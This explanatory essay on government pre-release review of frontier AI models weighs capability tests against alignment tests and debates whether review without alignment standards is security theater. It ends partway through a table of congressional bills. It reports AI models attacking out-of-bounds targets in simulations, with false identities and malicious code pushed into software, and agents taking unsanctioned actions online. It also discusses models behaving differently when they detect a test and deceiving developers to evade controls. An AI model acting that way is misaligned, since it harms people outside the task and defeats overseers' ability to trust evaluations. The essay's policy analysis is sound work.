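# Government review of powerful AI systems without agreed standards for alignment

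## What a mandated review is and what an alignment standard would be

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. Few companies can build one, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have led the field. For most of the technology's history, these companies decided for themselves when to release a model and what to test first. In 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June, invites developers to give federal agencies access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other partners get them.

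Suppose an agency has such a model for 30 days and must decide on the last day whether to allow its release (the order does not require this decision). Existing tests can show its staff whether the model is able to break into a company's computer network. The staff may also want to know whether the model would do so when nobody had asked it to. That depends on its alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. There is no agreed test of alignment, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether a review is worth having without one.

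### The forms of review

A mandated review is an examination of an AI system or its developer that the law requires, or that a government can in practice insist on. Such reviews can range in severity from a letter to a ban on release.

| Form | Who must act | What the reviewer sees | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the government that it has, or will soon release, a model of a certain kind | What the developer writes down | Nothing by itself, though the government may ask for more |
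| Pre-release testing | The developer hands over access and an agency runs tests | The model's behaviour on those tests, while access lasts | Whatever the rules attach to it: a warning to people at risk, a delay, or nothing |
| Audit | Outside auditors, often in the developer's pay, examine the company | Internal records and practices, and sometimes the model | A finding that the developer has to answer |
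| Licence | The developer applies and a regulator decides | Whatever the regulator demands with the application | Refusal, and the model stays off the market |

Licensing depends on a standard more than other forms of review do, because an agency needs grounds to refuse a licence but can receive notifications without deciding what makes a model good. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Neel Guha and colleagues, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concluded that none of them was straightforward. Licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for evaluation before release, which Guha and colleagues expected to take months, if not years, to establish. They were more positive about outside audits under government oversight, because these would let officials verify companies' claims without drastically increasing the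 government's own capacity.

A bad review result need not delay a model's release. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that developers lend new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before general release. If the center found that a model put hospitals, towns or businesses at risk of cyberattack, it would tell the federal cybersecurity agency, which could then pay for help finding and repairing weak points. To give defenders this time to prepare, the reviewer needs to know what the model can do, but not what it is inclined to do.

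Under approval regulation, the general name for a licence-like regime, a product may not go on sale until a regulator has seen test results and permits it. It differs most sharply from the other forms in its default, meaning what happens if the reviewer reaches no verdict. The default is refusal under approval regulation but release under the June order, since nothing in the text stops the developer on day 31. The default seldom matters when everyone trusts the test, because the reviewer nearly always gets an answer. But an honest reviewer of alignment may well have no answer after 30 days, in which case the default determines whether the system is released.

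### Voluntary, mandatory, and voluntary in name

Any of these forms can rest on law or on consent. The June order rests on consent, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The president probably could not have gone much further alone. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, to require AI testing, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier reviewed the same law and found that none of its powers neatly fits forcing a company to hand over a model.

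A voluntary regime cannot bind a developer who does not consent, which is the central criticism in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). A company that cooperates one year may also refuse the next.

Some review is also voluntary in name only. No statute obliges the developer to take part, but refusing would do it so much harm that no sensible company would refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) puts the US arrangement in this category, on the grounds that ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models away from the public, and that OpenAI soon afterwards limited a launch at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a fellow, likewise called the programme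 a de facto involuntary regime of licensing or preapproval. If both are right, the US programme counts as mandated review, whatever the order's wording.

Some cases are harder to classify as mandated or voluntary. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Whether this is mandated depends on what would happen to a company that withdrew, and no company has tried to.

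### Whether it can, and whether it would

Alignment is narrower than safety. A model perfectly aligned with its user's intentions can do great harm if the user is a criminal, unless its developer's intentions take priority. A badly misaligned model may be too weak to hurt anyone. A reviewer therefore needs both a capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do, and an alignment evaluation, which tests what it tends to do when it has a choice.

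The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has run both kinds of test on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its capability evaluation used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model broke into this network in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such activity because they wanted to measure the model's full capability.

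The alignment evaluation tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack out-of-bounds targets while completing a cybersecurity exercise. The model was not instructed to go outside the exercise, and other language models simulated its surroundings so that its actions could not reach a real computer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did attack such targets, and more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) gives the rate in the title of *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the victim relies on. GPT-6 Astra did this by inventing false identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

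Both tests concern breaking into computers and produce a number, but the numbers support very different conclusions. A capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. One success shows that the model can break in, and later failures don't change that. Failures are less informative, since the tester may not have pushed hard enough. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step attack on an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours, and the model's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget the testers allowed.

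An alignment evaluation tries to establish something close to a universal claim: that the model will behave as intended in every situation it meets, most of which the tester has never thought of. A single bad act can disprove this claim, but it can't be proved by any number of good ones. The tester also can't tell the model to try its best, because the test is meant to show what the model does unprompted. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI concedes much of this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing. In a revision six days after publication, the company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

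### What a legible standard consists of

A reviewer who has to approve or reject a system needs a legible standard, which is a written criterion that lets competent outsiders reach the same verdict from the same evidence. The standard must specify a measurable property, a procedure for measuring it, and a passing threshold. It also needs evidence that the measure predicts the harm people care about, because otherwise outsiders could agree on a result that doesn't matter.

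The crash test for cars has all of these. Under the US federal standard for frontal collisions, a laboratory runs a car into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour with instrumented dummies in the front seats. The laboratory measures, among other things, how violently each dummy's head slows down. Engineers take the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over the worst stretch of up to 15 milliseconds, raise it to the power of 2.5 and multiply by the length of that stretch in seconds. The threshold is 700. The link to harm came first from experiments in which researchers struck the heads of cadavers and looked for fractures, and regulators have since been able to check it against decades of road accidents. Because the criterion is so clear, the United States does not need to license each new car. Manufacturers certify their own, and the government buys some from dealers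 and crash-tests them.

American officials have compared such reviews to drug approval, but that comparison fits less well. Just Security notes that a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour changes with further training, how people use it, and the other systems it connects to. The public may therefore end up using a model that behaves somewhat differently from the one the agency examined for 30 days.

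A test of hacking ability can meet much of the standard set by the crash test. The property is fairly objective, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or does not. Just Security gives this as the reason a regulatory threshold is feasible for cyberattacks and much more contested for, say, help with biological weapons. The June order also provides for a threshold, which the director of the National Security Agency is to set. But the benchmark behind it is classified, so people without clearance cannot apply it, and it is not legible in the sense used here.

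The test scores are also weaker evidence about harm than they appear. In its report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute said that its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A later, harder network did not resolve this uncertainty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this network also had no security team on watch, and that a setup error gave the newer GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These gaps are familiar, though, and testers know roughly what they would have to build to close them.

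Alignment lacks more of what a standard needs. Researchers can count particular acts, such as attacks on forbidden targets, but they have not agreed on which acts, in which situations, determine whether a model is aligned. Nobody has set a threshold. A rate of 29.2% looks like a failure to almost anyone, but gentler scenarios than the ones the testers wrote would have produced a lower rate. The rate is therefore more useful for ranking models that went through the same scenarios than for passing or failing any of them. Test procedures exist, and other laboratories could repeat them, but because of evaluation awareness they may not measure how the model behaves outside a test.

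There is a little evidence that the measure predicts harm. In July 2026 some of the AI Security Institute's own exercises were connected to the live internet. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's report that in 122 attempts it found 19 instances of AI agents taking unsanctioned action online, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case a model opened an account on a code-sharing site and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project. The attempts failed, and the institute could not tell how far the model understood that the people were real. This is good reason to think that the simulated attacks reflect something models really do. A regulator choosing a threshold would also need to know how much real harm to expect from a model that scores 29% and how much from one that scores 3%, and the evidence does not establish this.

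So the agency in the example can reach a defensible verdict on whether the model can break into a network, but only form an impression of whether the model would do so. Some argue that such a review is security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them safer. Others reply that it still restrains developers, who will take more care if an outsider with the power to delay them will examine their model. Still others would have the agency leave alignment out of its verdict and check what it already knows how to check, such as hacking ability.

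## The case that review without alignment standards is security theater

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, coined the term "security theater" in 2003, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), a profile of him. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, reports that Schneier invented it specifically to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress set up to screen air passengers after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

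Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) distinguishes being secure from feeling secure. How secure people are depends on how likely an attack is and how much a countermeasure reduces that likelihood. People can feel more or less secure than they are. Security theater is security designed mainly to make people feel secure.

Schneier concedes that security theater is sometimes worth having. Some American maternity wards put electronic bracelets on newborns, which set off an alarm if anyone carries a baby through the door. He counts about 233 infant abductions in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, so the bracelets can hardly reduce the risk. But parents whose baby is away for tests are more frightened than they need to be, and a cheap bracelet brings their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier thinks posting soldiers with unloaded guns in airports after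 the 2001 attacks was probably justified for the same reason. Theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are, particularly if a politician or company has used it to avoid the hard work of protecting them.

This concession is hard to extend to AI because it depends on somebody knowing the real risk. The hospital could look up the number of abductions, but nobody can look up how often misaligned AI systems cause catastrophes, so nobody can say whether a reassuring review would correct the public's fears or make people complacent. Most critics of AI review also make a milder charge than Schneier's definition implies. They object to the effect of review, which sincere officials could also produce, and do not accuse officials of staging a show.

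### What the airport tests found

Airport screening is the best-known example of how an inspection can look thorough and miss nearly everything. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al., 2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover investigators tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints. One investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

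The figure came from officials who knew the contents of a classified report. Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, could not confirm it in public, but *TSA*, his testimony to Congress, is consistent with it. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were the same at all eight airports his staff tested. He also undercut an earlier TSA defence. The agency's head had told Congress in 2013 that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, but Roth's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training.

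Later results were better, but still not good. When Kerley and Cook, in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017), asked a source whether the failure rate in a new round was 80 percent, the source said they were "in the ballpark". Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Aviation Security* (2019) that the TSA had improved its own covert testing but still needed to fix the weaknesses the tests uncovered. Rahmanan notes that nine of those weaknesses were still formally open in September 2018. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026), the department restricted a key finding from the latest tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Five months after the auditors issued their report, the agency responsible for fixing the fault had not responded.

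Even for airport screening, experts dispute the word "theater". Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor, told Rahmanan that screening deters attackers. Hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, when universal screening began, although other things changed too. Schneier still lists taking off shoes among the rituals that make nobody safer, but CBS News reports that the auditors questioned whether scanners could yet find items hidden in shoes when the 2025 decision let passengers keep them on.

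After 25 years, experts cannot agree which parts of airport screening work, even though auditors can test it directly. An auditor with a fake bomb taped to his back knows that screeners should find it, and can count how often they miss it. Reviewers of AI lack this advantage. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether a reviewer notices, but they don't know how closely such a model resembles one whose misbehavior nobody intended.

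### From a missing test to a false assurance

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Misalignment is among the gravest dangers of a highly capable model, so a review that cannot assess it has not shown the model to be safe.
2. No agreed test separates a model that is aligned from one that only appears to be.
3. Without such a test, a reviewer cannot tell a developer's sound safety argument from an unsound one.
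4. The reviewer will approve most models anyway, because developers press for release and a refusal needs reasons.
5. Officials and the public will take approval as a sign that the model is safe, and will relax.
6. The review therefore makes people feel safer without making them safer, and it may do harm if they take more risks as a result.

Several of these premises are empirical, and some have better evidence than others. The best supported is that no agreed test for alignment exists. The history of other regulators can help show whether reviewers give in to pressure. Critics mostly assert, rather than show, how people react to an approval. How serious misalignment would be is a forecast, and people who accept all the other premises disagree about it.

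The argument that reviewers are helpless without an agreed test is partly a matter of logic, but it is too strong. Reviewers may still have some information without one. For example, when GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in the AI Security Institute's simulations, the institute learned something about the model. A more careful claim is that reviewers cannot tell good safety arguments from bad ones well enough to justify the confidence their approval creates.

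### Why regulators could not tell real solutions from fake ones

The fullest version of this argument came in 2023 from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. He begins with how engineers build modern AI. Earlier researchers looked for a theory of how thinking works and did not find one. Their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which produces capable systems that nobody can explain in detail. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called predicting a new model's abilities a "fun guessing game", and predicting its inclinations is harder still.

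Soares then imagines the claims that would reach a regulator. One company points out how rarely its model says offensive things. Another has evaluations showing that its model cannot deceive people yet. Others say that their model acts submissively, that they will have AI systems do the alignment research, or that they have set up their systems to report on one another. The regulator could not judge which of these claims would still hold for a system more intelligent than its makers without knowing why such systems behave as they do. Good answers from the model would not provide that knowledge. Soares says that GPT-4's skill with moral questions mostly showed that it could predict what people would say or want to hear.

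He also explains why the agency would not refuse everyone. The most truthful application would admit that the developer has no idea what is going on inside its system and needs a long time to find out, but nobody submits that application. The people who want to press on have money, power and status, and officials find it socially hard to keep saying no when they cannot name what is missing. A building inspector who refuses a permit can point to the absent fire escape, but an AI reviewer would have to reject every design without being able to describe an acceptable one.

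Governments do sometimes refuse AI developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models away from the public. But Soares doubts that an agency would keep refusing every developer until the science caught up.

Soares does describe conditions under which licensing might work. The world would first have to halt progress in AI capabilities and agree that the task was to understand the systems that already exist. Researchers would prove their understanding by doing things they can't do now, such as writing by hand small programs that do part of what a trained network does, or predicting a system's odd failures in advance. Several teams with such records would hold competing theories of how AI minds change as they grow. Officials could then follow the scientific consensus and license a team to test its theory by building a somewhat more capable system. Soares is not thrilled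 by this picture, but he thinks a civilization could perhaps survive it. The officials would not need to be cleverer than today's, because they would be choosing between theories that had already made successful predictions.

Even a good theory might fail the first time it mattered. Soares compares the problem to choosing a dictator. A country could test a candidate by letting him rule a small town, but he would know the townspeople could throw him out, so his conduct there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Any test before release has the same weakness if the model could overpower people only after release. Soares concludes that humanity should stop building such systems and look for another route to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers (uploading).

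Readers of the essay attacked its account of science. One argued that researchers finally have real thinking machines to study, and compared the essay's view to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science once people built planes. A defender replied that the field is closer to ancient medicine or cookery, with recipes that work but little ability to explain or predict how a particular system does what it does.

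A more damaging objection is that a regulator may not need a theory of the machine's thoughts, just as engineers developed car crash tests without a complete theory of the brain. The regulator might only need to know that certain designs and training methods reliably produce broad properties, such as accepting shutdown. One commenter gave the example of KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level and does not resist being switched off.

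But an AI system may behave better when it detects a test, which a crash-test dummy cannot do, and society survives the car accidents that show regulators where a crash test is wrong. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems whose first serious failure might be one that society does not survive. It is weaker for today's models, which fail often and leave records that researchers can learn from.

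### How review could make things worse

If Soares is right, a review is useless. Other critics describe ways in which it could do damage.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, proposed one in 2025. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to release a model, or to permit its release, while the problem remains open. An illegible problem is obscure, or falls into a common blind spot, and they may well release the model with the problem unsolved. (The word has a different job in "legible standard", which describes a test. Officials can understand a problem perfectly well and have no test for its solution.)

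Dai argues that work on highly legible problems may have a negative expected value. If officials permit release once the visible problems are solved, the world is exposed to the hidden ones until those are solved too. Solving the visible problems sooner, without speeding up work on the hidden ones, lengthens that exposure. A mandated review could strengthen this effect by turning the visible problems into a checklist. For example, a regulator might hold back a model until it stops attacking forbidden targets in simulations. The developer then trains the attacks away and gets approval. If the model has learned only to recognise simulations, that training has removed the only barrier to its release.

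The most common reply is that leaders do not wait for visible problems to be solved either. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their models regardless, solving a visible problem improves the released model without hastening its release. This reply is good where review is weak, but it works less well against approval regulation, which exists to make companies wait. Dai's worry therefore applies most to the strictest form of review and hardly at all to the June order, which does not make companies wait for a good result.

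Another reply, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that working on visible problems can help researchers solve hidden ones. By learning to align current models, they may acquire the skills they need for later models that no human can supervise directly. Dai would ask whether even less visible problems lie beyond those. One sympathetic reader went further than Dai and argued that fixing the visible problems makes the hidden ones worse. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

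Dai considers making a hidden problem highly visible almost as good as solving it. An agency that looks for unfamiliar failures and publishes what it finds would be doing what he recommends, even if its approvals were worthless.

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, is harsher about the people who do the testing. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, complained that policy organisations act as if their problem were persuasion, when most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI. A later essay of his criticises organisations that evaluate models, including the AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously. He argues that they have reversed the burden of proof by letting a developer carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. Because leading experts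 have warned of extinction and agree on little else, Alfour would require the developer to prove that its research will not kill everyone. He points out that the AI Security Institute says its tests are not comprehensive and do not aim to designate any system as safe.

He adds that the evaluators depend on the companies, which decide whether and when they get access to a model, and what they must keep secret. The head of METR said in an interview that none of its work to that point amounted to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to alert anyone. Staff move between evaluators and developers. Alfour says insiders have told him they cannot criticise the companies publicly for fear of losing access.

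Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, describes the same dependence in milder terms. METR receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. But she draws a different lesson and wants a network of university and nonprofit laboratories with their own computers and stable funding.

Alfour's essay drew several objections:

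- Laws on AI do exist, among them the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and one commenter credits evaluators with helping to get such rules passed. Alfour had written that evaluations make sense only if regulations force companies to act on them, and that no such regulations exist.
- Legislators are reluctant to require tests that nobody knows how to run, so somebody has to develop the tests first.
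- American drug regulation put the burden of proof on manufacturers in stages. Congress required proof that drugs work only in 1962, after a public outcry, and it built on agencies and rules that were already there.
- Financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because expertise is scarce. On this view critics should judge evaluators by what they do.

Alfour's complaint about the burden of proof is about whether models are released by default. If they are, an inconclusive test favours the developer, as he describes. Refusing release by default would require the developer to make the case for it, which is what Alfour wants. His point about evaluators' dependence is stronger, because changing the default would not by itself give them their own money or a right of access. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked or postponed a model. The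 Commerce Department's action in June showed that a government can at least withdraw one, and defenders of review consider that power very important.

Alfour also reports that, in his experience, people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. The charge of theater depends on claims like this one, and an adviser's impressions are weak evidence. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to people who understand what is being evaluated. That is a fair answer for expert readers of a published report, but it is less reassuring about the June order. The order's benchmark is classified, so the public would learn the verdict without learning what the testers had measured.

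Rules can also stay in force after the methods they prescribe are outdated. An agency has to require something it can check, and companies then spend their safety budgets on that, while researchers may discover that something else matters more. For example, a law written in 2023 might have required proof that a chatbot refuses harmful requests, which would be of little use in judging whether an agent will attack other people's software without being asked.

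*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of requirements being proposed before the technology to meet them is proven. Many proposals would require AI companies to watermark their models' output, although researchers dispute whether this can be done reliably for text. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) expects licensing to push companies to standardize their products to fit the requirements, and warns that the regime could become a lasting barrier that protects established firms.

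However, a rule need not specify a method. In the discussion beneath *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested one such rule, which would require each developer to publish a document stating what goals and constraints its AI systems are supposed to have and why it believes they have them. If the reasons were poor, at least everyone could see that. Kokotajlo was much less hopeful about rules built on evaluations and mitigations. He thought the largest companies would probably bend them in their own favour, and said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

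### The same doubt, opposite conclusions

Soares and Alfour want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development, but many people who want governments to do less share their doubts about what a reviewer can know.

Guha and colleagues come closest to a middle position. They ask whether companies could comply with a proposed rule and whether compliance would reduce the harm it targets. Compliance is a problem for licensing because a general-purpose model has so many uses that a single standard for all of them is hard to define. Auditing needs uniform criteria that auditors can apply, which are also hard to find. Where regulators ignore such limits, Guha and colleagues expect "window dressing" at best and perverse consequences at worst.

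Guha and colleagues also doubt that officials always choose the right target. In 2010 Congress held hearings on whether amateurs would use synthetic biology to make weapons, and the feared disasters did not happen. When similar fears arose about chatbots, Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT's knowledge of bioweapons with Wikipedia's and found that the two gave similar pointers. That comparison is too old to be much of a guide to current models, but their broader suggestion, that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controls on AI, does not depend on it. They still support regulation, but want it to take account of what is feasible.

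Lyons, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further. Writing in May 2026, before the order, he relied on a distinction between risk, where one can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where one does not know what might happen. He regards a drug's dangers as bounded and measurable, whereas a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs. Developers with full access to their own models have failed to stop them from inventing facts, so he doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe. He accepts that certification might reduce some risks, but his conclusion that it would provide "at most a false sense of security" is close to Soares's view.

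Lyons would rely on companies' own incentives, backed by lawsuits. His example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public after its own tests showed how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. No law required it to do so. The example does not show that a company would notice a model hiding its intentions, because what Anthropic found was a dangerous capability, which developers know how to test for. To Hatheway, the same decision showed that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives.

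Tabarrok offers a more general reason to trust firms over officials. A retiring farmer won't exhaust his soil before the last harvest, because that would lower the price of his farm. A politician near the end of a term has no such asset to sell, and so lacks this incentive. The same incentive should make an AI company protect its long-run value, but it fails, as lawsuits do, when the harm is larger than everything the company owns.

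Soares and Lyons could agree completely about the tests and still recommend opposite policies. If a review provides no information about whether a model is aligned, its result is no reason to treat one model differently from another for alignment reasons. The remaining choice is to stop all the models or release them all, which depends on how likely a disaster is and whether people could recover from one. Soares thinks a disaster is likely and that people could not recover from it, while Lyons expects mistakes that courts and competitors can correct.

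Two participants in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay put numbers on this difference. Matthew Barnett argued that if advanced AI would save many lives, a one-year pause in its development would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. About 0.7 percent of the population dies each year, so to be worthwhile the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause at the right moment would lower it by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10 percent and doubted that any policy could remove so much of it. An alignment test good enough to use for licensing models would also help settle this argument, because it would show how often capable models are misaligned.

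## The case that review restrains developers even without alignment standards

Soares and Lyons both judge a review by what officials could learn from it, but a review also gives officials power over a developer. They can make the developer wait, refuse it permission, attach conditions or demand documents, all without measuring alignment. Defenders of review argue that this power changes how developers behave, even when officials have poor tests.

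### How a reviewer can restrain a developer

The main AI safety bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes most of these powers. The simplest is the power to delay. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, before anyone has finished a technical assessment. During that time the developer can look for faults, and people who use similar systems may report new information. If nobody learns or repairs anything, though, the public gets the same model when the suspension ends.

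Refusal lasts longer, and Soares doubts that officials would keep refusing when they cannot say what a good application would look like. However, an official who does not know what would make a model aligned can still identify what an application lacks. For example, the developer may have skipped a test it promised to run, or left its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) open to theft.

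The Secretary could also issue a partial order under the bill, restricting a model only for particular users or purposes, or only while a named safeguard is missing. Such restrictions suit a model whose alignment nobody can judge, because they limit the damage if it turns out to be misaligned. For instance, officials might forbid a model to act on outside computers unless a person approves each step. They could check whether the developer complied without judging what the model is inclined to do.

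Disclosure restrains developers by letting other people act on what is disclosed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, including any in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This partly makes up for the missing alignment test, since officials would hear about serious deception without having to measure a model's tendency to deceive, though only if the developer had noticed it.

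Review may affect developers most before officials make any decision. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether American drug regulation could work for AI. They argue that compulsory testing and a veto, the two parts of approval regulation, reinforce each other. A regulator with a veto can dictate how companies test, because they need the results to get permission. It usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company tests more. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments, and little comes from the official decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company depends on future approvals and has good reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator. AI developers replace their products much faster than drug companies do, which should make this incentive at least as strong for them.

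Some evidence suggests that developers need the pressure of outside review. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Employees who raise such warnings would have a stronger argument if an outside reviewer could stop the launch.

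Yet developers also restrained themselves that month without a regulator's veto. After disclosing that its models had broken into or probed government websites, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to slow down. Four customers then filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A legally required delay for every developer would largely avoid that problem and would not put the most cautious company at a disadvantage.

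Restraint does not guarantee safer models. Extra testing helps only if it finds problems, and a company that depends on a reviewer's good opinion may just get better at impressing reviewers. The case for restraint is strongest where almost any extra care or time would help.

### The argument over a stop button

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed requiring developers to get official approval for training runs above a certain size and to follow safety standards. In an online discussion of the plan, one sceptic asked how the group would ensure that such a law improved safety on balance. The sceptic expected officials to push rules that were at least six months out of date in a national emergency, and years or decades out of date otherwise.

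Another participant gave the example of systems built on language models, which might turn out to be the safest kind of AI agent. If a law held them back, people would face later, more dangerous agents without harmless ones that could have protected computers and given researchers something to practise on. A supporter of regulation answered that the law would probably hold back the later agents too, but then retreated to the weaker claim that giving regulators a stop button is clearly beneficial.

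The replies raised several difficulties:

- **How often officials would use it.** A large project can bear only so much risk. If its builders must worry about being stopped, they have less room for untried techniques, as one participant thought had happened to construction under California's environmental review law. A rarely used button would do little of this harm.
- **Who would hold it.** Civil servants, Congress and anyone able to file a lawsuit would all use it differently. In a related discussion, another participant wrote that a powerful regulator needs somebody at the top who really understands AI, and that such people would probably hate the job.
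- **Where the standards would come from.** The plan required a licence and compliance with standards, which goes well beyond a stop button, and critics wanted to know who would write the standards and enforce them.
- **What would happen to safety research.** If every large training run needs approval, so does every safety technique that researchers can only try at that scale. The supporter could not think of a safety technique that a regulator would plausibly ban.

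That last answer addresses the fear of a ban better than the fear of delay, since officials who like a technique may still delay the model that uses it. The supporter's narrower claim holds up fairly well, as long as officials seldom use the stop button. But the less often they use it, the less it does about models whose alignment is merely uncertain. Using it requires officials to recognise an emergency, while licensing requires them to decide on every model.

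### Why the default decides so much

Suppose a reviewer examines ten models and finds that one is dangerous and one is safe enough, but cannot tell whether the other eight are. The default decides those eight cases, so nine models reach the public if the default is release and only one does if it is refusal. A better test would reduce the number in doubt, but with today's alignment tests, nearly every capable model is in doubt.

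Uncertainty about a model's safety counts against release under approval regulation, but in favour of it under most other forms of review. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe a strict version in which developers would have to argue that a model is safe before they begin to develop it. The government would permit release only when it could assure the public that the model was aligned and safe. No government can honestly give that assurance today, so this rule would amount to a ban on new frontier models until the science improved. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept approval regulation, but Congress would have to create it, and normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

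Alfour's complaint about the burden of proof was already familiar in 2023, when critics of AI companies' voluntary safety policies feared that governments would copy those policies into law. One person who shared their concern pointed out that if developers instead had to prove safety, they might only be able to get the evidence by building the system that the rule forbids.

Drug regulators allow trials in stages, starting with a few people. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer give a model to a small group before a larger one. This would work for faults that show up gradually and do limited damage, but would work badly for a model that could escape its developer's control during the first stage.

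### Who must prove what in Congress

Three recent proposals divide the burden of proof differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill's sponsors. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which *Politico* published in October.

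| Proposal | What keeps a model off the market | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer has not taken part in the government's evaluation programme | The developer must comply, but need not prove that the model is safe |
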